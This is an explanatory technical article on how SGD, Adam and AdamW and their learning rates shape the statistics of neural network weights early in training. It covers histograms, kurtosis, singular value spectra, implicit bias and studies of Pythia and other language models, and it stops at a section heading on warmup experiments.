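# How optimisers and learning rates shape neural network weights early in training

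## What are weight statistics, and how can an optimiser favour some of them?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, most of which are weights. In the simplest kind of layer, the weights form a matrix, W. The layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by W, adds a constant to each result and then applies a simple non-linear function. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The optimiser is the rule that works out each change from a batch of examples, and the learning rate sets how large the change is.

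Weight statistics are numbers that summarise many weights at once. They can describe the weights' typical size, extremes or arrangement. People mostly choose an optimiser because it lowers the error quickly, but two optimisers that lower it equally well can still produce weights with different statistics. Some of these differences appear within the first few thousand steps.

### The update rules

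The weights cannot all start at zero, because every unit in a layer would then receive the same changes and learn the same thing. Practitioners usually draw each weight at random from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. One common method sets the variance to 1 divided by the number of inputs to the layer, which keeps signals from growing or shrinking as they pass through. The weights in a layer with 1,000 inputs then start with a standard deviation of about 0.032.

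The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. Its gradient has one entry per weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases, so a small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss. Calculating the gradient over all the data at every step would take too much computing power, so each step uses a noisy estimate from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data.

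Write θₜ for the weights after step t, gₜ for the mini-batch gradient at that step and η for the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is then

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η gₜ

SGD with momentum keeps a velocity u, which starts at zero and accumulates past gradients:

uₜ = β uₜ₋₁ + gₜ,  θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η uₜ

Here β, the momentum coefficient, is the fraction of the old velocity kept at each step, often 0.9. If the gradient stayed constant, the velocity would build up to 1/(1−β) times the gradient, or ten times for β = 0.9. This is why η/(1−β) is called the effective learning rate. Some papers, including *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, 2024), write the rule without a velocity, as a gradient step plus β times the previous displacement. The two forms are equivalent when the learning rate is constant.

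Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced, keeps two running averages for every weight:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1−β₁) gₜ,  vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1−β₂) gₜ²,  θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

For each weight, m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. β₁ and β₂ set how slowly past values fade from m and v. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so the optimiser uses the corrected versions m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1−β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1−β₂ᵗ). The constant ε only prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

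The division of m̂ by √v̂ matters most for the weights. Multiplying every gradient by 100 makes both m̂ and √v̂ 100 times larger, so the step stays the same. Each step moves a weight by roughly η at most, and a weight with tiny gradients can move as far as one with large gradients, starting from the first step.

AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction λ-dependent at each step:

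θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) − η λ θₜ₋₁

The older approach adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. This is equivalent to decaying the weights directly in plain SGD, but not in Adam. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that Adam also divides the penalty's gradient by √v̂, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW keeps the decay outside this division. The paper's original version did not multiply the decay by the base learning rate, so its λ values do not carry over to the form above, which is the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). That guide gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models. With that value and η = 0.001, the decay removes 0.01% of every weight at each step.

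### The histogram of single weights

The simplest statistics ignore where the weights sit in the matrix. The mean is usually close to zero. The RMS weight, the square root of the mean squared weight, measures their typical size. The norm of the matrix (its Frobenius norm) is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so it equals the RMS weight times the square root of the number of weights.

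Two more statistics measure how far the weights have moved from their starting values and what share of them have changed sign. The second is of interest early in training because lasting sign changes mostly begin then, according to a derivation in *Sign Lock-In* (2026).

Kurtosis measures how extreme the outlying weights are. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the weights' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their average squared deviation, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian. If half of 100 weights are +1 and half are −1, both averages are 1, so the excess kurtosis is 1 − 3 = −2, the lowest possible value. Changing one +1 to +10 and one −1 to −10 raises the average square to 2.98 and the average fourth power to 200.98, so the excess kurtosis rises to 200.98/2.98² − 3, or about 19.6. The RMS weight rises only from 1 to 1.73. Kurtosis is therefore a sensitive measure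 of a heavy tail, but a few weights can change it sharply.

### The spectrum of the whole matrix

A weight matrix also acts as a whole, turning and stretching the vectors it multiplies. Its singular values are the stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) doubles every vector, so its singular values are 2 and 2.

Shuffling the four entries can give a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). This matrix turns the vector (1, 1), of length 1.41, into (4, 0), stretching it by a factor of 2.83, and it sends (1, −1) to zero. The singular values are now 2.83 and 0. The mean, the RMS weight, the norm and the kurtosis are unchanged because the entries are the same four numbers.

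Something does survive the shuffle. The squares of the singular values always add up to the squared norm, 8 in both cases, so the rearrangement only changes how the matrix shares out a fixed total. The stable rank puts a number on that: it is the squared norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, and it falls here from 2 to 1. (Muon, a newer optimiser, works at this level directly: it makes the singular values of each update to a matrix roughly equal before applying it.)

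To know whether a spectrum is unusual, one has to know what chance alone produces. For a matrix with N rows and M columns, N at least as large as M, the convention is to study the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which are the squared singular values divided by N. If the entries are independent, with mean zero, variance σ² and no heavy tail, then for large matrices the eigenvalues fill the Marchenko-Pastur range:

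from σ²(1 − 1/√Q)² to σ²(1 + 1/√Q)², where Q = N/M

With σ = 1 and Q = 4, the eigenvalues range from 0.25 to 2.25. The singular values range from σ(√N − √M) to σ(√N + √M), so a random matrix of 4,000 by 1,000 with σ = 0.02 has singular values between about 0.63 and 1.90. The upper edge is sharp. For layers at least 400 wide, the largest eigenvalue varies randomly by no more than about 0.02, according to *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). An eigenvalue well above the edge, called a spike, is therefore good evidence that the matrix is not just random numbers.

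The same work includes an example of how much the bag-of-numbers view can miss. A small network with three hidden layers was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, using SGD with η = 0.01 and β = 0.9. In one 512-by-512 layer, the norm hardly changed between the start and end of training, but the largest eigenvalue rose from about 3.2 to about 7.2, with several spikes well outside the bulk, and the stable rank roughly halved.

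*SETOL* (2025) also applied the shuffling test to a real layer, taken from the older image classifier VGG16. The layer's spectrum had a heavy tail, but after its entries were permuted, the tail disappeared and the Marchenko-Pastur shape returned. So a layer can have a heavy-tailed spectrum without heavy-tailed individual weights, because the large eigenvalues can come entirely from how weights of ordinary size are arranged. "Heavy tails in the weights" can therefore refer to either the spectrum or the individual weights, and the phrase is not always used carefully in the literature.

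The two levels are not fully independent, however. A few enormous entries will produce a spike wherever they are in the matrix, and so will a mean slightly off zero. Adding 0.002 to every entry of the 4,000-by-1,000 matrix above shifts the mean by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which is hard to see in a histogram. But it creates a singular value of about 4, twice the random maximum, and shuffling the entries does not remove it.

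Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, looked for such surviving spikes in a small network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits for up to ten million steps. They found none in the first layer while the network still did well on new digits, and nine after its accuracy had collapsed. Kurtosis was a less dependable signal because it tracked overfitting in their small language model but not in a transformer trained on modular addition. Their runs lasted far beyond early training, so they matter here mainly as a warning against inferring one level from the other.

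### Implicit bias with two weights

Large networks usually have more weights than the training examples can determine, so many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well. Implicit bias is an optimiser's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others when the loss does not favour them. If the loss had a single lowest point and every optimiser reached it, the final weight statistics would not depend on the optimiser.

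For example, suppose a model has two weights that only need to satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses this one-example dataset. The pairs (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (−1, 1) all satisfy the equation, as does every other point on the line through them. Training starts from (0, 0) with learning rate η = 0.1 and minimises the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)², whose gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 1) times (1, 2).

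Gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient. Sign descent subtracts η times its sign, so both weights move by exactly 0.1.

| Step | Gradient descent | w₁ + 2w₂ | Sign descent | w₁ + 2w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.15, 0.3) | 0.75 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| 3 | (0.175, 0.35) | 0.875 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 |
| Limit | (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | (0.333, 0.333) | 1 |

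(Sign descent overshoots at step 4 and then hops back and forth, so it needs a shrinking learning rate to settle at its limit.)

Both methods end with zero loss, but gradient descent reaches the solution with the smallest norm (0.447, against 0.471 for sign descent), while sign descent reaches the one whose largest weight is smallest (0.333, against 0.4 for gradient descent). In the table, every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent can only move along that direction, and from zero it reaches the line of solutions at the point nearest zero. As Gunasekar and colleagues explain, changing the learning rate, the mini-batches or the momentum does not move that endpoint, provided the method converges. Changing the starting point does move it. For example, from (1, 1), gradient descent ends at (0.6, 0.2), the solution nearest that start.

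Sign descent is relevant in practice because Adam is a smoothed version of it. With β₁, β₂ and ε set to zero, Adam's step is η times the gradient divided by its absolute value, which is η times the gradient's sign. Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, treat sign descent as steepest descent under a different measure of length. Among all steps with no entry larger than η, it takes the one that lowers the loss most, to a first approximation. Gradient descent does the same among steps of a given Euclidean length. Full Adam, started from zero on the two-weight problem, also ends at (0.333, 0.333). This follows from a lemma that Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*.

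The lemma covers only problems that have a solution in which all the weights have the same size and a particular pattern of signs, so it does not establish that Adam always finds the solution with the smallest largest weight. Such a solution always exists for one equation but usually not for several. Gunasekar and colleagues also give an example with two equations and three weights in which steepest descent, under another measure of length, ends at a point that depends on the learning rate. Even as the learning rate goes to zero, that point is not the smallest solution by that measure. These results are all for linear models with a squared loss. In classification the loss may have no finite minimum, and the theory then describes the direction in which the weights grow. For real networks, the two-weight example suggests a mechanism to look for, but the statistics have to be measured.

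### What "early" and "bias" mean

Early training here means the first few thousand steps. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) set the cutoff at 4,000 steps in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, or ten passes through the data for their small image classifiers. Any such cutoff is a convention, since a step at a high learning rate can change the weights far more than a step at a low one.

A claim that an optimiser is biased toward some statistic, such as a larger RMS weight, can mean three things. It may describe a transient, in which the statistic changes quickly for a while under one optimiser and the gap between optimisers later closes or stops mattering. It may describe a steady state, in which weight decay shrinks the weights about as fast as updates grow them, so the RMS weight stays near a level that lasts only while the settings stay the same. Or it may describe the final solution,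 as in the two-weight example, where the difference remains after the loss has reached zero and training has stopped.

If a run with a high learning rate has larger weights at step 1,000, the learning rate may favour larger weights, or the run may simply be further along in training. Measurements at a single step cannot distinguish the two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, address this by comparing runs at equal training loss instead of equal step counts. In their controlled experiments, most of the learning rate's effect then disappeared, but the strength of Adam's division by past gradients still clearly affected how the updates were spread over the network. They measured updates, not weights, so the result does not show what happens to RMS weight or kurtosis, but the same check would apply to either.

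## What happens to the weights in the first few thousand steps?

Frankle and colleagues tracked ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 272,000 parameters, through its first 4,000 training steps on CIFAR-10. They used SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9, a little weight decay and mini-batches of 128 images, and repeated the run from five random starts. A full run lasted 160 epochs, or passes through the data, and reached 91.5% accuracy by the end.

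The weights moved fastest in the first ten steps or so, when gradients were very large. Their distance from the starting weights grew rapidly, and many changed sign. The gradients then shrank until around step 200, grew again and levelled off by step 500. Over this period, the average magnitude of the weights and the share whose sign differed from the start both rose quickly. Accuracy had reached 55% by step 400, more than halfway to its final value.

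After step 500, the magnitudes, the sign changes and the distance from the start kept growing, but more and more slowly. Only 9% of the signs changed between steps 500 and 2,000, a slowdown we would expect from the derivation in *Sign Lock-In*. Accuracy was close to 80% by step 2,000. The two fast phases together took less than 1% of the full run.

### Is the histogram enough?

Frankle and colleagues altered the weights partway through training and then resumed training to test how much of the early progress such summary statistics capture.

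This kind of damage can be hard to see in a full-size network, so the researchers used pruned networks. They trained the whole network to the end, removed the 20% of weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the others to their values at some early step, and repeated the cycle until few weights remained. When they reset to step 500 or later, a network with 16.8% of its weights could still match the original's accuracy. Resetting to step 0 gave worse results, and resetting to a step after 2,000 gave essentially no further improvement. Something in the first 500 to 2,000 steps had prepared the weights to train well.

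The table shows how altering the weights affected this benefit. The size of a change is the standard deviation of the difference between the altered and unaltered weights at step 500.

| Change to the weights | Size | Effect at step 500 | Effect at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the magnitudes, restore the signs from step 0 | 0.033 | Part of the benefit remains | Part remains |
| Keep the signs, restore the magnitudes from step 0 | 0.042 | No benefit remains | Part remains |
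| Shuffle the weights within each layer | 0.143 | No benefit remains | No benefit remains |
| Shuffle the weights within each filter | 0.092 | Slightly better than shuffling within layers | Slightly better than shuffling within layers |

(A filter is a small block of weights that the network slides across the image.)

Shuffling the weights within a layer leaves their histogram unchanged, but the shuffled network trained no better than if it had been reset to its random initial weights. At least for these networks, a histogram taken at step 500 therefore does not capture what the first 500 steps achieved.

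Shuffling swaps each weight for a random other weight from the same layer, which changes it by about 1.4 times the layer's standard deviation. Perhaps any disturbance that large would do the same harm. Frankle and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise to the weights instead. At step 500 the pruned networks tolerated noise of between half and one times the standard deviation of the starting weights, and at step 2,000 they tolerated somewhat more. Across all the alterations, the size of the change predicted the resulting accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of −0.67 at step 500 and −0.73 at step 2,000.

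But the size of an alteration does not fully explain its effect, because the alterations that mixed signs and magnitudes from different steps were similar in size and gave quite different accuracies. Keeping the signs also helped once the magnitudes were roughly right. At step 2,000, shuffling only among weights of the same sign did much less damage than shuffling freely. Earlier work on smaller networks suggested that the signs alone were enough, but these results contradict that for deeper networks.

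The same team tested which kinds of training produce the useful state. Training first on random labels did not help. Training the network to detect how far an image had been rotated, which needs no labels, worked, but took 40 epochs to match what ordinary training achieved in 1.25. Training on blurred images with correct labels also took about 40 epochs. Combining blurring with rotation helped VGG-13 but not ResNet-20. Much of the early change therefore seems to depend on the images themselves, and correct labels make it happen far faster.

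If the histogram is not enough, the arrangement of the weights must matter, and some of it is visible in small networks. De Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025), in *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, trained small fully connected networks on four datasets using mini-batch gradient descent. They calculated each unit's share of the total absolute weight coming in from the previous layer and its share of the total going out to the next. Training made the two shares correlate, so units with strong inputs tended to have strong outputs. The strong connections lined up into channels from the input to the output within the first five of 250 epochs. A histogram cannot show these channels because it does not record which unit a weight belongs to. The channels did not form when the starting weights had a large spread, but some of those networks still reached high accuracy, so channels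 are not necessary for learning.

### Histograms from language models

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are much larger than these networks and usually trained with Adam or AdamW. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward layer (or MLP), which processes each word separately. In the attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which other words each word draws on, and the value and output matrices carry the information across.

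*Basic facts about language models during training*, a study by the AI safety company Conjecture, tracked these matrices through the training of Pythia, a family of language models from 2023. The research group EleutherAI trained every Pythia model on the same data in the same order and released the saved weights. Conjecture examined five model sizes, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using one snapshot every 1,000 steps over a run of roughly 140,000 steps.

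The individual weights started out Gaussian, but their distributions then changed differently depending on the type of matrix. The query, key and value weights, which Pythia stores together, shifted fairly suddenly at around step 20,000 towards a logistic distribution, a bell curve with a taller peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian and an excess kurtosis of 1.2. The feed-forward weights made a similar shift within the first few thousand steps and had settled by step 20,000. The attention-output weights stayed close to Gaussian throughout. Conjecture saw the same pattern at every model size.

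The study has only one snapshot per 1,000 steps, so it cannot show whether the feed-forward shift took 300 steps or 3,000. The query-key-value shift came at step 20,000, well after the first few thousand steps.

The weights' distribution is only approximately logistic. When Conjecture plotted the weights' quantiles against those of standard distributions, none fitted well. Most of the bulk still looked Gaussian, while the most extreme weights lay further out than they would in even a logistic distribution. In the feed-forward matrices, these outliers developed slowly, after the overall shape had changed.

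The weights also changed in size. The norms of the feed-forward matrices rose quickly, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then fell. The fall was smaller in larger models and closer to a plateau in the largest. Attention norms followed broadly the same pattern but varied much more from block to block. Conjecture suspected that weight decay caused the fall, and *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) derives the separate forces that push weight norms up and down under AdamW. Conjecture also wondered whether the learning-rate schedule explained why so much changed between steps 20,000 and 40,000, but one of Pythia's developers replied that they knew of nothing special at those steps.

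For *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, Han (2025) trained a 12-block GPT-2-style model from scratch, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001, and tracked the standard deviation of the query, key and value weights in every block. The standard deviation rose sharply in the lower blocks within the first few thousand steps, but more slowly and smoothly in the upper blocks. It eventually settled into a different narrow range in each block.

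### Gaussian in the middle, heavy in the tails

Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about feed-forward weights. Ding ignored the signs and fitted a Weibull curve to the magnitudes in each matrix. Under this curve, the fraction of weights with a magnitude above x is

exp(−(x/scale)^shape)

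The scale describes how large the weights are, and the shape describes how unevenly their magnitudes are distributed. A lower shape value means more weights are far smaller than the typical one and more are far larger. Ding discarded the smallest 10% and the largest 10% of magnitudes before fitting, so the result doesn't describe the tails of the distribution.

Gaussian weights of any spread give a shape of 1.205 under this procedure, and exactly logistic weights would give about 1.16. Ding's fits to 12 trained models from seven families can be read against these two values:

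| Weights | Fitted shape (median for each model) |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward matrices, all 12 models | 1.186 to 1.204 |
| Query and key matrices, five models in which several query heads share a key head | 1.10 to 1.16 |
| Stored-together query-key-value matrices, five Pythia models | 1.05 to 1.18 |
| Query and key matrices, OLMo-1-7B and OLMo-2-7B | 0.76 to 0.99 |

The feed-forward medians end up less than 2% below the Gaussian value in models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. In Pythia, the feed-forward and attention-output matrices were also close to that value at the earlier checkpoints Ding compared, including steps 1,000 and 10,000. The query and key matrices clearly depart from it.

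Ding and Conjecture mostly agree on the attention matrices. In Pythia, both found a marked departure in the query-key-value weights and little change in the attention-output weights. But in OLMo-1-7B, whose query and key matrices departed furthest, the attention-output matrices in the middle layers also fell to about 1.04.

The disagreement is over the feed-forward weights, and considering the tails separately resolves most of it. Ding also examined the discarded extremes in eight of the models and found isolated outliers in all eight. In a typical block, the largest weight was 7 to 28 times the 99th percentile of the magnitudes, depending on the model, compared with about 2 times in a Gaussian matrix with a few million entries.

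The two findings fit together in Pythia-70M. At step 1, its largest feed-forward and attention-output weights were about as large as the fitted curve predicted. By step 5,000, a single weight had reached a magnitude of about 1.0, nearly ten times the 99th percentile, and by the end of training it had reached 1.2. Meanwhile, the bulk of the distribution hardly changed shape. This account matches Conjecture's quantile plots, which show a Gaussian-looking bulk and extreme outliers, better than it matches Conjecture's description of a shift to a logistic shape. A logistic feed-forward matrix would score 1.16 in Ding's fits, but the median scores are all higher.

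Whether trained weights appear Gaussian can depend on which weights a study excludes. In *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, Si, Jiang and Shen (2025) examined nine large language, vision and multimodal models and concluded that nearly all their weights follow a Gaussian distribution. Before measuring kurtosis, they removed every weight more than three standard deviations from the mean. The models' average kurtosis then ranged from 2.83 to 3.33, close to the 3 of a full Gaussian. But a Gaussian truncated the same way has a kurtosis of 2.83, and eight of the nine models exceeded that.

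The weights they removed, those beyond three standard deviations, made up between 0.49% and 0.82% of the weights in those same eight models, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian and 0.86% for a logistic distribution. The ninth model, LLaVA-NeXT, matched the Gaussian on both counts. So although the histograms that Si and colleagues published look like bell curves, most of the models have two to three times as many large weights as a Gaussian would.

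Smith (2026), in *Learning in Curved Weight Space*, published a histogram of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's weights that shows the same pattern in a single model. Their standard deviation is only 1.7 times that of a standard random start, but the largest weight, 1.23, is about 30 times the largest in such a start. About 0.05% of the weights are larger than 0.1 in magnitude, nearly 20 times the share in a Gaussian with the same spread. The growth figures are rough because Smith assumed a starting distribution instead of using the model's own initial weights, but the excess of large weights over a Gaussian does not depend on that assumption.

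Such outliers pushed the excess kurtosis as high as 446 in one of the blocks Ding measured. Kurtosis also varied so much between feed-forward matrices that it could not separate them from the query and key matrices of OLMo-2-7B. The shape of the distribution's body, however, separated the two groups well.

### How pooling can imitate a heavy tail

A histogram can also look heavy-tailed because it combines groups of weights with different spreads. Suppose half the weights come from a Gaussian layer with standard deviation 1 and half from a Gaussian layer with standard deviation 2. The average square is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. A Gaussian's average fourth power is three times its variance squared, so the two layers have 3 and 48, and the average is 25.5. The excess kurtosis of the pooled weights is then

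25.5/2.5² − 3 = 1.08

Each layer on its own scores 0. Together they come close to the logistic distribution's 1.2, although neither layer has a heavy tail.

Ding shows this happening in a real model. Pythia's designers gave some types of matrix a larger starting spread than others, and in the 70M model the ratio is 1.9. Ding pooled the feed-forward and attention-output weights at step 1, before training had noticeably changed them, and got a fitted shape of 1.153 instead of 1.205. Logistic weights would give roughly the same value, but these were still random Gaussian numbers. By step 5,000 the pooled value had risen to 1.183, probably because training brings the spreads closer together. Someone who saw only the pooled values might wrongly conclude that training had made the weights more Gaussian.

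Pooling could also account for Conjecture's results if each histogram covered several layers, but it is unclear whether they did. Conjecture plotted the matrix types separately, which rules out the mixture in Ding's example. However, layers of the same type start with the same spread in Pythia, so a histogram that combined them would begin Gaussian and grow heavier tails as their spreads diverged. Conjecture saw some attention blocks grow much more than others, and Han measured spreads that diverged with depth in a different model.

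Pooling may have too small an effect to explain the shifts, however. At the end of training, the largest scale Ding fitted to a block of Pythia-410M was only about 1.22 times the smallest. Pooling Gaussian layers whose spreads differ by that much gives an excess kurtosis of at most 0.12. The spread of the query-key-value weights could vary more between layers than that of whole blocks, and storing the query, key and value matrices together also pools them. So pooling could explain part of the query-key-value shift and is a weaker explanation for the feed-forward shift, but no published measurement settles either case.

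Pooling weights from different layers cannot explain everything, because it does not produce a lone weight ten times larger than the 99th percentile. Han also plotted a single attention matrix through training, to avoid mixing in other layers. Most of its weights gathered near zero, while a few grew large.

Sometimes a histogram of a network's weights has an odd shape because training has produced two kinds of hidden unit. In the first few layers of the larger Qwen models, Ding found feed-forward matrices with a second population of very small weights. In one layer, about 27% of the hidden units had much weaker weights than the others in all three feed-forward matrices.

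### Changes that the histogram misses

Weights can change a lot while their histogram barely changes. Ding compared 360 matrices from five Pythia models at the start and end of training. In 347 of them, the weights had moved further than the norm of the starting matrix, and many final matrices pointed in directions almost unrelated to their initial ones. The feed-forward and attention-output histograms still kept nearly the same shape.

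*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) measures structure that such movement can produce. It compares the output weights of each hidden unit in a feed-forward layer with the model's representation of every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, giving one score per word. In OLMo-2-7B, the kurtosis of these scores began near zero, rose sharply early in training and then stabilised. High kurtosis means that a unit strongly favours a few words. It differs from the kurtosis of single weights, and in Ding's fits the typical feed-forward matrix of the same model still has a nearly Gaussian body. As in the shuffling experiments, the learned structure is in how the weights are arranged.

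Readers of Conjecture's study suggested starting a model with the weight distribution that training normally produces. If the model learned much faster, the distribution would matter, and if it learned at the same speed, the distribution would probably be a side effect. Garbers and Oh (2026) ran a related experiment in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*. They measured the norms and spectra of eleven trained GPT-2-style models and built starting weights that imitated them, layer by layer. They then trained a 24-layer model for 90,000 steps from each kind of start.

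The three imitations did no better than an ordinary random start, reaching validation perplexities between 21.93 and 22.24, compared with 21.68 for the random start (lower is better). Copying the weights of a Chinese GPT-2 model, apart from its word embeddings, also gave 21.68 on the English data, and did better than the random start on some other tests and worse on others. Garbers and Oh used one random seed, so the small gaps may be noise, but there is no sign of the large speed-up some readers had hoped for. They matched the size and spectrum of the matrices only roughly and did not copy the histogram of individual weights, so the original suggestion would need its own test.

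### Which of these changes come from the optimiser?

These observational studies cannot isolate the effect of the optimiser or learning rate on the weights. Frankle and colleagues used the same learning rate and momentum for all their networks. Conjecture, Ding, and Si and colleagues analysed models that other people had already trained, and Han followed a single AdamW run. Even within Pythia, the learning rate varies with model size, peaking at 0.001 for the 70M model and 0.00012 for the 6.9B model. Ding's comparison of these two models therefore cannot separate the effect of the learning rate from that of size, depth or the spread of the initial weights.

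A heavier tail in the weight distribution of a model trained with Adam might come from Adam, but it might equally come from the training text or the architecture. Separating these causes requires training the same network on the same data and changing only the optimiser or the learning rate. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues did this in *Bug or Feature²* (2026) with a small network on CIFAR-10 over its first 100 steps, and found that both choices affected how far and how fast the weights moved.

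## What does a single step of SGD or Adam do to the weights?

SGD and Adam update the weights differently from the first step. For example, three weights might have first gradients of 1, 0.01 and −0.0001, with a learning rate of η = 0.001 for both optimisers.

SGD moves each weight by −η times its gradient, with or without momentum, because the velocity has had no time to build up.

Adam takes more arithmetic. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the two running averages after one step are

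m₁ = 0.1 g₁,  v₁ = 0.001 g₁²

Bias correction divides m₁ by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and v₁ by 1 − 0.999 = 0.001. This leaves m̂₁ = g₁ and v̂₁ = g₁², so the β values cancel out and the change to the weight is

−η g₁ / (|g₁| + ε)

Unless the gradient is nearly as small as ε, this is η times the sign of the gradient, with a minus in front.

| Gradient | Change under SGD | Change under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
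| 0.01 | −0.00001 | −0.001 |
| −0.0001 | +0.0000001 | +0.0009999 |

(The third Adam step falls short by 0.01% because of ε, here 10⁻⁸. A gradient of 10⁻⁸ would move its weight by only half of η.)

### What this does to the histogram

SGD usually runs at a much higher learning rate than Adam, so the relative sizes of the steps in the table matter more than their absolute sizes. With η = 0.1 and a typical starting standard deviation of 0.02, plain SGD would move the first weight by five standard deviations in one step. The third weight would need 2,000 steps to move by one standard deviation if its gradient stayed constant. Early in training, SGD therefore mainly moves the weights with large gradients, while Adam spreads the movement over all the weights.

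At η = 0.001, twenty Adam steps in the same direction move any weight by 0.02, a full standard deviation of the initial weights. Few weights get twenty gradients in a row with the same sign. If the gradients were pure noise, each gradient would add a total movement of about η in a random direction, and a typical weight would need about 400 steps to travel that far. Both figures are well within the first few thousand steps. Warmup, which raises the learning rate from near zero to its peak, delays the movement. With a linear warmup over 1,000 steps, a weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction instead of twenty.

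The same total squared movement can change the shape of the weight distribution in different ways, depending on how it is spread across the weights. Suppose every weight in a Gaussian layer with standard deviation 0.02 moves by 0.02, half of them up and half down, regardless of where they started. The RMS weight rises to 0.028 and the excess kurtosis falls from 0 to −0.5. If only 1% of the weights move, by 0.2 each, the total squared movement and the new RMS weight are the same, but the excess kurtosis rises to about 24.

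Real gradients are less tidy than either case, and Adam can still produce outliers if it pushes a few weights the same way for long enough. The weight in Pythia-70M that reached a magnitude of about 1.0 by step 5,000 must have had something like a thousand steps' worth of consistent pushing, since the peak learning rate was 0.001. (A sign-like step can also add a spike to the matrix's spectrum, even though no single weight moves far.)

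### Why Adam's first steps are too large

Adam's later steps are usually much smaller than its first step of η, because m̂ averages over more gradients as training goes on. At step 1, m̂ is a single noisy gradient, but by step 50 it is a weighted average of many, and much of the noise has cancelled.

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, worked out the size of this effect for the case where a weight's gradients are independent from step to step, with mean zero and variance σ². Written out in full, the running average is

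mₜ = (1−β₁)(gₜ + β₁gₜ₋₁ + β₁²gₜ₋₂ + … + β₁ᵗ⁻¹g₁)

Squaring it gives products of different gradients, which average to zero, and squares of single gradients, which average to σ². Only the squares remain, and their coefficients form a geometric series:

E[mₜ²] = (1−β₁)² σ² (1 + β₁² + β₁⁴ + …) = σ² (1−β₁²ᵗ) (1−β₁)/(1+β₁)

Bias correction divides mₜ by 1−β₁ᵗ, which divides the square by (1−β₁ᵗ)². Since 1−β₁²ᵗ equals (1−β₁ᵗ)(1+β₁ᵗ), one factor cancels:

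E[m̂ₜ²] = σ² × (1+β₁ᵗ)/(1−β₁ᵗ) × (1−β₁)/(1+β₁)

The corrected v̂ averages σ² at every step, so σ² drops out when Adam divides m̂ by √v̂. The last factor never changes, and it sets the eventual step size: √(0.1/1.9), or 0.23η for β₁ = 0.9. The middle factor shrinks towards 1 as t grows. Early steps are therefore larger than later ones by a factor of

√((1+β₁ᵗ)/(1−β₁ᵗ))

| Step | Inflation for β₁ = 0.9 | Typical step size |
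|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.00η |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.45η |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.33η |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.26η |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.23η |

If the right step size is the same at steps 1 and 1,000, a learning rate that suits step 1,000 is therefore more than four times too high for step 1. Correcting v but not m would give a first step of 0.1η, and the step size would then grow to 0.23η.

Bias correction gives the right step size when the gradient is constant, because mₜ is then exactly (1−β₁ᵗ) times the gradient. Kingma and Ba justify it under the weaker assumption that the average gradient stays roughly the same over the first steps. Laing and Orvieto (2025), in *Simplifying Adam*, object that even this assumption rarely holds, because the gradient changes quickly as soon as the weights start to move. In the GPT-2 runs of Kosson and colleagues, successive gradients tended to point in opposite directions, which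 inflates the early steps more than the formula predicts.

### The warmup experiments of Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi

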